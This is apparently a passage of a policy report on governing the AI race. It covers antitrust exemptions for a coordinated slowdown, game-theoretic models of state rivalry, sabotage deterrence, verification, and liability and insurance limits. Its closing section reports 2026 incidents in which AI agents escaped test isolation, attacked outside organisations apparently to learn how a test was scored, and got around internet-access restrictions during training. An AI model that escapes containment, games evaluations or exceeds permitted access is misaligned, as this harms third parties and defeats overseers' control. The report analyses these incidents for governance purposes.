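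### The case against an exemption

Opponents of an exemption argue that the companies have not shown why they need one. Antitrust law already permits joint testing and warnings about specific dangers. The antitrust lawyer Miller thinks existing procedures leave more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Amodei asked for a waiver for certain conversations, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

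Developers could also profit from a slowdown even if the danger were imaginary. Frontier developers spend enormous sums on new models largely because their competitors do. If they all agreed to train less often, each could save money, sell its existing models for longer and worry less about falling behind. An honest safety agreement might therefore have the same terms as a cartel, and a court would struggle to tell them apart. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that the company calling for a slower race currently leads it. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) calls the plan a sort of cartel of the largest American companies.

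An antitrust exemption would also let a few unelected executives choose how quickly an important technology develops. They might slow down too little to protect the public, or restrict useful products while continuing dangerous work in private. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse and want a different structure for safety talks until the government takes the lead.

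These are good reasons to refuse a general exemption, but weaker reasons to refuse a limited one under which a public body would approve each pause, set its length and publish the terms, because the companies would not be deciding alone. Felstead, who wants more legal protection for cooperation on safety, also opposes a general exemption and says any mechanism would need conditions to stop companies from using it for ordinary collusion. The opponents' claim that existing law is sufficient is convincing for information sharing but much less convincing for a binding joint pause.

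The disagreement matters less if Congress imposes limits, as Amodei asked it to in November. Some critics want Congress to go much further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Democrats made large gains in the November elections and may push for new rules when the next Congress meets in January 2027. But Trump opposes broad restrictions on AI development, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds majority in both houses.

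## Rivalry and restraint between states

A government can make every developer in its country slow down at once, which no developer can do. Such a law gives none of them an advantage over the others, and it avoids the antitrust problem. But it doesn't bind developers abroad, and no higher authority can punish a state that breaks a promise to restrain its own developers. A state that falls behind can also lose more than income, because a stronger rival might threaten its independence.

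### The security dilemma

When a state arms to protect itself, its neighbours may feel less safe and arm in response, which can leave them all in more danger. John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950, and Robert Jervis analysed it with game theory in 1978 (Dasdan, 2025, *The Tragedy of Productivity*). The dilemma can arise even if every state wants peace, because none can be sure what the others intend.

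AI makes states' intentions especially hard to judge. From outside, a government that buys chips to defend its networks looks much like one that plans to dominate its neighbours. Restraint is hard to judge too, since a law that slows commercial releases might leave a military laboratory free to continue.

The threat to security also raises the level of trust a state needs before it paces. In the coordination game at the start of the report, pacing alone had a payoff of 0, and pacing was worthwhile only if the rival was at least two-thirds likely to pace. Suppose pacing alone also endangers a state's independence, which lowers that payoff to −6. If *p* is the chance that the rival paces, pacing is worth 4*p* − 6(1 − *p*) and racing is still worth *p* + 2. Pacing is then worthwhile only if *p* is above 8/9, or about 89%, even though both states still prefer mutual restraint.

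Fear of falling behind could lead to war as well as to careless development. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) discusses the worry that AI could find a rival's nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, or create an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such attempts. Even if he is right, a government that believed its deterrent was about to fail might be quicker to use its nuclear weapons in a crisis.

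### Three responses to the rivalry

The main strategic proposals all take seriously the possibility that the first state with superintelligence could dominate the others, but they differ on what a rival would do.

| Position | If one state slows down, its rival... | If one state tries to dominate, its rival... |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a democratic lead | takes the lead | falls behind and has to negotiate |
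| Racing defeats itself | holds back too, if it can check | spies, attacks or races |
| Sabotage deters | has no project to sabotage | disables the project |

#### Keeping a democratic lead

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a fuller case for competing fiercely the same year. He argued that if the United States had a comfortable lead, it could use part of it for safety work at the most dangerous stage, then use its strength to negotiate international safety rules.

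This plan depends on the American government using the country's lead to slow AI development. A company that slowed down alone would soon lose its place to an American competitor, so the government would have to slow them all. Rendall and colleagues doubt that it would, because the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be properly aligned. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 is weak evidence that the government would slow them.

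The plan also assumes that China would watch the United States approach dominance without stealing the technology or attacking the project. Even if China did neither, the winner would still have to be trustworthy. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent, but an American monopoly could allow an American leader to create such a dictatorship.

The argument for racing is strongest against slowing down alone. If China were certain to race whatever the United States did, American restraint would give China the lead and might not make the world any safer. The argument depends heavily on how certain that is, and advocates of a race tend to assume it.

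#### Why a race might defeat itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the assumptions behind the case for racing but argue that they count against it. These assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. If so, an American project to build it would threaten China's survival and give China good reason to stop it, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres.

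The United States could avoid this danger in only a few ways. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no rival to race. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely given its size. Or China might hold off on attacking because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side would have time to spare for safety. Spying wouldn't remove the danger either, because the American lead disappears if China can steal the research, and China has more reason to attack if it can't.

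If AI could give one state a decisive military advantage, loss of control is also more likely. Gradual improvement would give other states time to catch up or intervene, so a decisive advantage probably requires AI to improve extremely fast. Methods for controlling one system might then fail on a much more powerful successor that arrived soon afterwards. Even if control succeeded, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, and could use it to carry out a coup.

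Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, their name for a coordination game like the stag hunt. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table reverses these last two payoffs, which would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival does.) If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so it should hold back if *p* is above about 11%. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

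The 11% depends on how much better mutual restraint is than a race. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, a state would need to be more than 50% confident. And a government that expected to win the race and keep control of its AI might value winning above mutual restraint, which would turn the game back into a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman's argument should persuade a government that accepts all the dangers they describe, but it is much less likely to convince one that thinks superintelligence is science fiction or expects AI to bring only gradual military gains. Katzke and Futerman accept that a state could seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence.

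#### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a way for states to restrain one another without trust, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state began a project that might let it dominate the others, they could disable the project, for example with a cyberattack. Knowing this, no state would expect to finish such a project, so none would have much reason to start one. The three say they are analysing a situation that may soon exist and are not calling for attacks on other countries' AI facilities.

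For this kind of deterrence to work, states must be able to detect a dangerous project, be able to stop it, and make a believable threat to do so. Rendall and colleagues question the last two conditions. A cyberattack might fail, and a missile strike on a data centre in the United States or China would be an attack on a nuclear power. It is hard to imagine either country risking nuclear war over what looks like ordinary commercial research, although one might if its rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

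Sabotage also differs from nuclear deterrence in its timing. A country retaliates after a nuclear attack, when there is little doubt that one has happened, but it has to sabotage an AI project before the AI is finished, using intelligence that may be wrong. Even a small yearly chance of mistaking a harmless project for a dangerous one would add up over time. And a state that expects sabotage may hide or fortify its data centres, which makes its intentions look worse.

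Sabotage and a treaty depend on much of the same information. A state that can find a secret project in time to disable it can probably also detect a violation of an agreement. If such projects are easy to hide, neither approach will work well.

### How a gap between rivals affects risk

According to *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), whether a large lead makes the world safer depends on how hostile the rivals are and how capable the trailing one is. Advocates of a lead assume that a large gap does make the world safer.

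In the model, two states gradually learn about a technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build, which is more likely to win the race but more likely to cause a disaster for both. A disaster reduces each state's utility by 1, and losing the race reduces the loser's utility by *e*, the level of enmity, which is between 0 and 1.

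A simplified case shows why enmity matters. Suppose the laggard is certain to lose if it waits. If it rushes out a risky system, it has a 20% chance of winning, a 30% chance of causing a disaster and a 50% chance of losing anyway. Count the harm to the laggard as 1 for a disaster and *e*, its level of enmity, for losing. Its expected harm is then *e* if it waits and 0.3 + 0.5*e* if it rushes, so it will rush if *e* is above 0.6. If its chance of winning were only 5%, with the same risk of disaster, it would rush only if *e* were above 0.86.

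A laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile tends to wait, and the danger rises if it catches up. A capable and very hostile laggard is already cutting corners to have a chance, so the danger falls if it catches up and no longer needs to. The leader may also take more risks in response to a reckless laggard.

Stafford and colleagues assume that a disaster is worse than losing, but some officials might disagree. *Superintelligence Strategy* recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warns that similar thinking could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control. If losing is as bad as a disaster, a state that is behind will rush whenever rushing gives it any chance of winning. Persuading a rival that it could survive losing the race may therefore reduce the danger more than a longer lead would.

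These results make it hard to say whether American limits on chip exports to China are good for safety. The limits could reduce the danger if they left China too far behind to compete, but increase it if they left China only slightly behind and convinced that the United States meant to dominate it. A leader could also encourage the laggard to give up one technology by sharing others, as in *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022).

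### When it helps to know a rival's strength

Better information about a rival can either calm a race or intensify it. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extend the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which safety costs speed and the team with the highest score always wins. In their version, two states compete and luck plays a part. If one state's score is higher by *d*, its chance of winning is

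1 / (1 + e^(−*md*)),

where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if *m* is 1, 77% if *m* is 6, and 98% if *m* is 20.

Suppose each state knows the other's capability and losing to a successful rival is 90% as bad as a disaster. By the paper's formulas, two equally capable states choose a safety level of 2/(0.9*m*), capped at 1. They take no risk if *m* is 2, but accept a 26% chance of disaster if *m* is 3 and a 63% chance if *m* is 6. If one state is ahead by one unit of capability and *m* is 6, the leader chooses full safety. The chance of disaster then falls to about 10%, and disaster happens only if the reckless laggard wins by luck.

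In the model, learning a rival's strength reduces risk when the rival turns out to be far ahead or far behind, and increases it when the two are close. With one set of parameters, openness reduces risk overall if *m* is below about 6 and increases it if *m* is higher. So openness is more likely to help while nobody knows which research will succeed, and may become dangerous once a small lead in computing power or talent almost guarantees victory. Risk in the model is also higher when both states run risky tests, because a state's caution slows only that state but makes both safer.

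Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb was feasible, spending had risen steeply, and physicists were keeping their results secret instead of publishing them. The war could also explain much of that change, so the case is consistent with the model but doesn't test it.

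Their model leaves out agreements between states. Two closely matched states that learn each other's strength will cut back on safety if they can only compete, but the same information could let each check that the other is keeping to an agreed limit. This is one reason for states to agree on limits before they open their laboratories to foreign inspectors.

### What an agreement would have to verify

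An agreement to hold back would probably limit large training runs, the chips they require, and the internal use of powerful models. Outsiders can observe some of these activities without a developer's cooperation.

| Limit | What outsiders can observe | What requires access |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | The construction and power use of very large data centres | Whether the computers are training a new model or serving customers |
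| Chips | Factories, supply chains and large purchases | Where each chip ends up and what it is doing |
| Internal use of models | Very little, apart from leaks and warnings from staff | Whether an unreleased model is helping to build its successor |

Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification because a project to build superintelligence would currently need the largest data centres, which are hard to hide. They also suggest using outside auditors, whistleblowers and controls built into chips. They acknowledge that detection would be harder if developers could train a model across many scattered sites, or needed far fewer chips. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware.

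Internal use of AI is the hardest to check from outside and may matter most, since AI that improves AI could quickly change which state is ahead. A satellite can't distinguish a data centre that answers customers' questions from one that runs thousands of automated researchers. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden internal progress makes pacing harder to sustain among companies, and they think their results might also apply to the United States and China. American developers have promised to admit evaluators, who could supply some of the missing information. But China would need a reason to trust them, and so far it has no equivalent arrangement to offer in return.

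Inspection also creates a risk for the state that allows it. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare mainly because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often also reveal military secrets. The problem is worse for technologies with both civilian and military uses. Katzke and Futerman think a ban on superintelligence could largely avoid this problem, because a superintelligence project would look different from civilian AI and states could keep it separate from military computers. That is doubtful while commercial developers are the closest to superintelligence, because inspectors would have to look inside the same companies whose models run businesses and support armed forces.

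The race to build long-range nuclear missiles shows what can happen without verification. Soviet leaders exaggerated their progress in the late 1950s, and by 1957 the US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that when the United States discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. A reliable count would have removed one reason for the American build-up. But the United States still went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so information alone did not produce restraint. AI is also harder to count than missiles, because a state can copy a model in secret and two data centres of the same size can hold models of very different ability.

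#### How reliable must verification be?

The 11% threshold in Katzke and Futerman's game suggests that weak verification could be enough, but another of their examples requires much stronger verification. In that example, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if the United States holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. It would hold back only if inspections lowered the 20% to below 10%.

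The required reliability falls as racing becomes more dangerous. If building the system also carried an independent 15% risk of war, the total risk would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.85 = 23.5%. The United States would then do better to hold back even with a 20% chance that China was cheating.

How long a violation takes also matters. Suppose inspectors visit every month and have a 50% chance of noticing a secret project each time. A project that needs a year has a 1 in 4,096 chance of escaping notice, but one that needs only two months has a 1 in 4 chance. Similarly, Tan argues that verification can slow a race during development but becomes unstable near the end, when one side could break out. An agreement is therefore safer if its limits apply well before the dangerous level of capability, so that a cheating state would still need a long time to reach it.

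Dasdan argues that AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons on every point the paper compares, including verification and the ease of entering the race. As evidence, the paper cites the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years despite international talks on such weapons. The war is weak evidence about the United States and China, because countries already at war have little to gain from mutual restraint.

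### The United States and China

The United States has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race, even though President Trump has written that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" It has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports, for example by letting Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. If the government expected the first superintelligence to determine the world's future, it would be unlikely to let China buy the chips needed to build one.

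Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence either. Neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy and technology controls that characterised the nuclear arms race, and China's public statements and behaviour do not suggest that it is trying to get there first. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the claim that China is racing for lasting dominance came almost entirely from people and organisations linked to the United States. Technology companies, which benefit from light regulation, do much of the lobbying.

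This evidence comes from public statements, so it can't rule out a secret programme. But it does weaken the claim that China is certain to race, on which the case against American restraint depends. Also, if the United States races because it thinks China is racing, China may decide that it has to race too, which would make the belief true.

The size of the gap between American and Chinese models is similarly uncertain. Trump says the United States is ahead, but tests of AI capability are imprecise and often misleading. The two governments may also disagree about who is winning, and spying could close a gap quickly. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a wide gap makes the race safer when both sides recognise it. The gap offers much less protection if the laggard doesn't recognise it or if it is narrower than the leader thinks.

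In September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI. The talks could help the two governments agree on which capabilities are dangerous, though they don't limit what either country builds. A shared view of the danger would matter because, in the RAND model of two countries, the one that sees less danger accelerates and the other follows. The British prime minister has called for a broader, global pact. Few countries could currently afford to build a superintelligence, so an agreement between the United States and China would cover much of the immediate risk. Wider membership would become more important if the cost fell.

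Rendall and colleagues think joint research on AI safety might succeed even if attempts to limit development fail, because whichever country finished first would then be more likely to know how to control its system. But in one example from Stafford and colleagues' model, with fairly low enmity, both states refrain from using their most powerful systems when each use carries more than a 20% risk of disaster, and deploy them at every opportunity when the risk is below 17%. A safety advance that lowered the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Further advances would eventually make the race safer, but until then shared safety research would work best alongside a limit on deployment.

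## Why liability, insurance and learning from accidents fall short

Most countries can control dangerous activities at home without relying on treaties or companies' promises. Courts make firms pay for the harm they cause, insurers charge more for riskier work, and legislators tighten the rules after accidents. This works reasonably well for cars, factories and medicines. But all three methods need people and institutions to survive the accident, and none might survive an existential catastrophe.

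### Harm larger than the defendant can pay

A firm that has to pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses what happens when the firm cannot pay in full. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because he loses everything either way.

Suppose an AI developer worth $1 trillion releases a system that has a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion of harm, which is close to a year of the world's output. The expected harm is

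0.01 × $100 trillion = $1 trillion.

The developer can't lose more than it owns, so the most it can expect to pay is

0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion.

It bears 1% of the expected loss, and everyone else bears the other 99%.

This distorts decisions about whether to release and how much to spend on safety. If the release would earn $50 billion, the developer comes out $40 billion ahead on average, although the expected harm is 20 times the earnings. A $20 billion safety measure that halved the risk would save society an expected $500 billion but save the developer only $5 billion, so the developer has no financial reason to buy it.

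Even $10 billion is probably too high. Much of a technology company's market value reflects expected future profits, which would vanish in a disaster before any court could award them to the victims. If the disaster were extinction, no one would be left to sue or to hear the case, so the expected payment would be zero.

A developer's incentive to reduce risk also depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Suppose the measure that halves the risk costs $8 billion. Under strict liability, it lowers the developer's expected payment by $5 billion, too little to justify the cost. Under negligence, a developer that buys it owes nothing after an accident, so its expected payment falls by the full $10 billion.

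A negligence rule can therefore make a firm that couldn't pay for the harm take more care. But a court has to know how much care was appropriate, and a careful developer can still take a risk that isn't worth taking. Victims also have to show what the developer did wrong, which may be hard when nobody can fully explain a model's behaviour. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil's summary of his longer article, identifies the need to prove negligence as one of the two main weaknesses of current American law.

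### Losses that insurers cannot spread

An insurer needs to know roughly how often a loss happens, and it needs most of its customers to avoid the loss in any given year. House fires meet both conditions. A house has about a 1 in 300 chance of a fire each year, according to the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the politician and economist Andrew Leigh. An insurer with 30,000 houses can expect about 100 fires a year, and if it holds enough money to pay for 130, it can cover its claims in more than 99 years out of 100.

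If all 30,000 houses stood in one dry forest, they might burn together or not at all. Each house would still have a 1 in 300 chance of burning each year, and an average of 100 houses would burn per year. But the insurer would have no claims in most years and 30,000 in a bad one, and paying those claims would take 300 years of premiums. An AI catastrophe would resemble the forest fire, because copies of one system could be running everywhere. Insurers also have no record from which to calculate its probability.

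Nuclear power raised similar problems in the 1950s. American insurers together could offer only $60 million of cover per plant, far less than a serious accident might cost. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government cover and freed plant owners from liability above the combined $560 million. Today each plant carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all American reactors share the excess, up to a total of about $16 billion. Congress would decide whether to pay for anything beyond that.

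Japan has no such cap, but this made less difference in practice than in law. The operator of the Fukushima plant had unlimited liability for the 2011 accident. The costs passed $100 billion, and the operator survived only because the government financed the compensation and took control of the company.

The American nuclear liability scheme can pay out because an accident at one reactor leaves the others running and their owners solvent. After human extinction, no other AI developers would be left to contribute. Insurance premiums would not be a useful warning either. An insurer that sold cover against extinction would never have to pay a claim, so competition would push the premium towards zero whatever the risk.

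### Charging for the danger in advance

One way to fix liability is to make developers pay while they are still solvent and courts still exist. Compulsory insurance could do this, and many countries already require it of drivers. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) considers a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, he can expect to pay $1,000. If he has to buy $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000, so he is less likely to take up the activity unless its benefits justify the risk. Cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point would also save him $500 instead of $100, as long as the insurer notices and lowers the premium.

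If the insurer can't observe how careful a policyholder is, compulsory cover can make the policyholder less careful, because the insurer pays for the accidents. In Shavell's earlier article, a well-insured nuclear utility skimps on training its workers because the insurer can't judge the training. An AI insurer could check how a developer protects its models from theft, but it would struggle to judge how seriously researchers investigate a model's odd behaviour. Evaluators working inside the company could supply some of this information.

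Compulsory insurance is promising for accidents that cost billions, but if the loss were $100 trillion, neither the developer nor its insurer could pay. A simpler rule would require each developer to hold assets equal to the damage it could cause, but no company has $100 trillion, so the rule would amount to a ban. Courts could also hold parent companies or shareholders liable. That would give the people who control the developer a reason to restrain it, but their combined wealth would still be far too small to cover such a loss.

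A tax could cover the part of the expected loss that a developer could never pay. In the trillion-dollar example, that part is $990 billion, and a tax that high would stop the release. But an official who thought the chance of disaster was 0.01% would set the tax at $9.9 billion, and the release might go ahead. A tax can be charged before any accident happens, but setting it requires an agreed probability of disaster, and estimates of AI risk commonly differ by a factor of 100.

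#### Punishing the smaller accidents

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil thinks most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for compensation to be feasible. He therefore proposes that when a developer causes a smaller accident that courts can handle, they add punitive damages for the catastrophe that the same conduct might have caused.

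Suppose the trillion-dollar developer's system also has a 10% chance of causing a $100 million accident. To charge for the whole $1 trillion of expected catastrophic harm, the damages after such an accident would have to be

$1 trillion ÷ 0.1 = $10 trillion,

which is ten times what the developer owns. The most it could pay is $1 trillion, for an expected penalty of $100 billion. That is ten times the $10 billion it faces under ordinary liability, though still only a tenth of the expected harm. If the chance of catastrophe were 0.1% instead of 1%, damages of $1 trillion would be enough. The method therefore works best when the risk of catastrophe is low and smaller accidents are much more likely.

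American courts would be unlikely to award such sums under current law. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. Punitive damages of $1 trillion for a $100 million accident would be 10,000 times the compensation. A court would also have to estimate how likely the catastrophe had been, and respected experts would give it very different estimates.

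Developers might also prevent the accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe any less likely. For example, a company might train a model to avoid small, visible mistakes without fixing whatever would make it dangerous if it had more power. The smaller accidents would then stop, and so would the warnings they provide. Weil acknowledges this danger and would allow punitive damages only if the most cost-effective ways to prevent the smaller harm would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. This limit is sensible, but courts could apply it only if someone understood how the two kinds of failure were connected.

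At a Harvard Law School talk in February 2026, Weil combined punitive damages with strict liability and with insurance requirements that rise as a model's capabilities become more dangerous. The combination is stronger than any one of these measures alone because compulsory insurance could pay for large accidents that would bankrupt a small developer.

#### Liability in a race

In Tan's model, a shared catastrophe doesn't discourage racing, but a penalty that falls only on the side that deploys does. If the penalty for a failed deployment is *D*ₚ, racing starts when the value of the AI, *V*, is above

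(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*ₚ) / *π*,

where *π* is again the chance that the system is safe and *I* is the cost of deploying it. The table uses the same numbers as before, with *π* at 0.9, *I* at 10 and a catastrophe that costs each side 1,000.

| Penalty for a failed deployment | Value at which racing starts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11 |
| 100 | 22 |
| 500 | 67 |
| 1,000 | 122 |
| 2,000 | 233 |

The penalty has to be 2,000, twice the loss a catastrophe would inflict on each side, to delay racing until 233, the point where deployment becomes worthwhile for the two sides together. Tan calls this the double liability rule and admits that nobody could put up that much money if the loss were global ruin. But the smaller penalties in the table also delay the race, so a partial penalty is still useful.

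Tan wants developers to hand over the money before deployment, through an independent account or a catastrophe bond. A developer would lose it by deploying a system without an independent safety certificate, whether or not any harm followed. This removes the need to collect a fine after a catastrophe that leaves no one to collect it. Tan doesn't point out that it also lowers the amount required. In the formula, a developer pays only if its system fails, which happens 10% of the time. If it pays every time it skips certification, a penalty of 200 has the same effect as one of 2,000, because (10 + 200)/0.9 is also 233.

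For the trillion-dollar developer, an equivalent penalty would have to match the $1 trillion of expected harm, which is everything it owns instead of 100 times as much. The scheme would then rely mainly on certification to catch dangerous systems, since a certified developer would keep its money even if its system turned out to be dangerous. Tan also accepts that a developer might gladly forfeit the money if deploying first would give it lasting dominance.

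### Fines, and approval before release

Regulation doesn't depend on what a company can afford, but legislators often wait for a disaster before they regulate. In 1937 Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine containing a poisonous solvent, killed more than 100 Americans. The law did not yet require its manufacturer to test it for safety. The next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. That rule has since protected millions of people, but legislators could not make a similar improvement after ruin.

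Some governments have regulated frontier AI before a disaster, but the fines they allow are tiny compared with the harm a disaster could cause. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for providers of general-purpose models. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.5 billion, or 0.15% of the expected harm in the example. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

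The two state laws fine developers mainly for failing to publish their safety plans or report dangerous incidents. The fines aren't meant to pay for a catastrophe. Still, a company that might gain billions by hiding an incident has little to fear from a fine of $1 million.

The state laws also set the threshold for catastrophe far below ruin. California's law covers risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. New York's law uses the same $1 billion figure. A $100 trillion loss would be 100,000 times as large. A low threshold is useful for collecting warnings, because it makes developers plan for accidents that the world would survive. But it would be a mistake to assume that a rule strict enough for a $1 billion loss is also strict enough for extinction.

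The European Union's power to restrict a dangerous model or order its withdrawal from the market is stronger than its power to fine. Requiring approval before release would go further, because a developer without a licence couldn't legally proceed, whether or not it could pay for the damage. But drug regulators can rely on trials that expose only a few volunteers to the risk, and there may be no equally small trial for a system that might escape human control. A model can also be dangerous during training or internal testing, so approval may have to come before training begins.

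Shavell points out that safety rules are limited by what the regulator knows, and that a firm that obeys them doesn't pay for the risk that remains. Both points are part of the case for liability. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability should be the main way to govern frontier AI. He is replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see it as a "gap-filler" until governments regulate properly. Weil's argument is strong for accidents that a developer can pay for, because the developer usually knows more than any regulator about how to prevent them. Liability can reduce the risk of ruin only indirectly, by holding developers liable for smaller accidents, so governance would have to rely more on approval.

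### Why governments neglect rare disasters

People eventually notice ordinary environmental damage, such as overfishing, and can learn from experience to prevent it together. In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, Wiener (2016) argues that rare catastrophes are different because societies misjudge them, neglect them and get no practice at handling them.

Wiener gives three reasons why unlikely but unrecoverable outcomes are hard to govern. The first is the unavailability heuristic. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example, and nobody can recall a human extinction. The second is mass numbing. Concern doesn't grow in proportion to the number of victims, so the death of 8 billion people doesn't feel 1,000 times worse than the death of 8 million. The third is underdeterrence. People who create the danger have little reason to fear punishment, because the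 harm could exceed the value of everything they own or destroy the courts that would punish them.

Politicians also get little credit for prevention. Suppose a minister removes a 1% annual risk of disaster at the start of a four-year term. Even without that action, there was a 96% chance of no disaster during the term, so voters see the bill but no obvious benefit. According to the Australian Treasury lecture, an individual voter also gains almost nothing by studying such risks, because one vote hardly affects them. Crisis responses are much more visible than prevention, so governments tend to prefer them.

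Wiener also thinks the public worries less than experts about rare catastrophes and more about dangers it has experienced. AI fits this pattern only partly, since the polls Häggström cites show wide support for slowing it down. But people who support a slowdown may still base their votes on issues such as taxes or healthcare.

Wiener argues that the best reason to act early is that nobody could learn from the disaster afterwards. He considers uncertainty alone a weaker reason. The effects of a new medicine may be very uncertain, for example, but doctors can give it to a few patients and stop if those patients fall ill. Wiener also warns that badly chosen precautions can waste effort on the wrong danger or create another catastrophic risk.

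### Do smaller accidents teach the lesson?

Many people hope that AI will cause a serious but survivable accident before it causes an unrecoverable one, and that governments and developers will then become more careful. They call such an accident a warning shot. Tan gives three possible examples: a trading system that sets off a financial crash, a program that cuts power to hospitals to balance the electricity grid, and criminals who use AI to create a new pathogen.

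Warnings from other dangers have had mixed results. The Australian Treasury lecture lists SARS, H1N1, MERS, Ebola and Zika as outbreaks that should have prepared the world for a pandemic. Yet in early 2020 many rich countries lacked enough protective equipment and testing capacity for COVID-19. South Korea did better, partly because it had reformed its testing system after a deadly MERS outbreak in 2015, which gave it more reason to change than countries that had only read about MERS.

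People can also learn the wrong lesson from surviving an accident. Pieces of insulating foam had hit space shuttles on many flights without destroying one, and NASA's managers came to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem. In 2003 a piece of foam damaged the wing of *Columbia*, which broke up during reentry.

Tan predicts that a warning shot will not slow the AI race by itself. It may convince both sides that a catastrophe would be worse than they thought, but in Tan's model this doesn't delay deployment, and it gives a developer that thinks it is safer than its rival another reason to hurry. Tan's one exception is an accident severe enough to make governments impose liability or force the winner to share its gains.

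The prediction dates from May 2026, so the events of that summer are a fair test of it. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large group of AI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from the outside world. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

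OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic said it had stopped some outside tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, the leading companies made public pledges. These steps count against the simplest version of Tan's claim, in which rivals carry on at full speed whatever happens.

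The race continued, though. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time, on 3 September, less than two months after the attack. Anthropic released a new model later that month, and Google announced one. On 20 September an OpenAI agent got around the restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI then paused training its most capable models, and Reuters reported a week later that the company had shelved the release planned for October. The pause in August had evidently not prevented another escape. The White House accord that month was voluntary, so the accidents had not yet led to the binding penalties that Tan thinks would make a difference.

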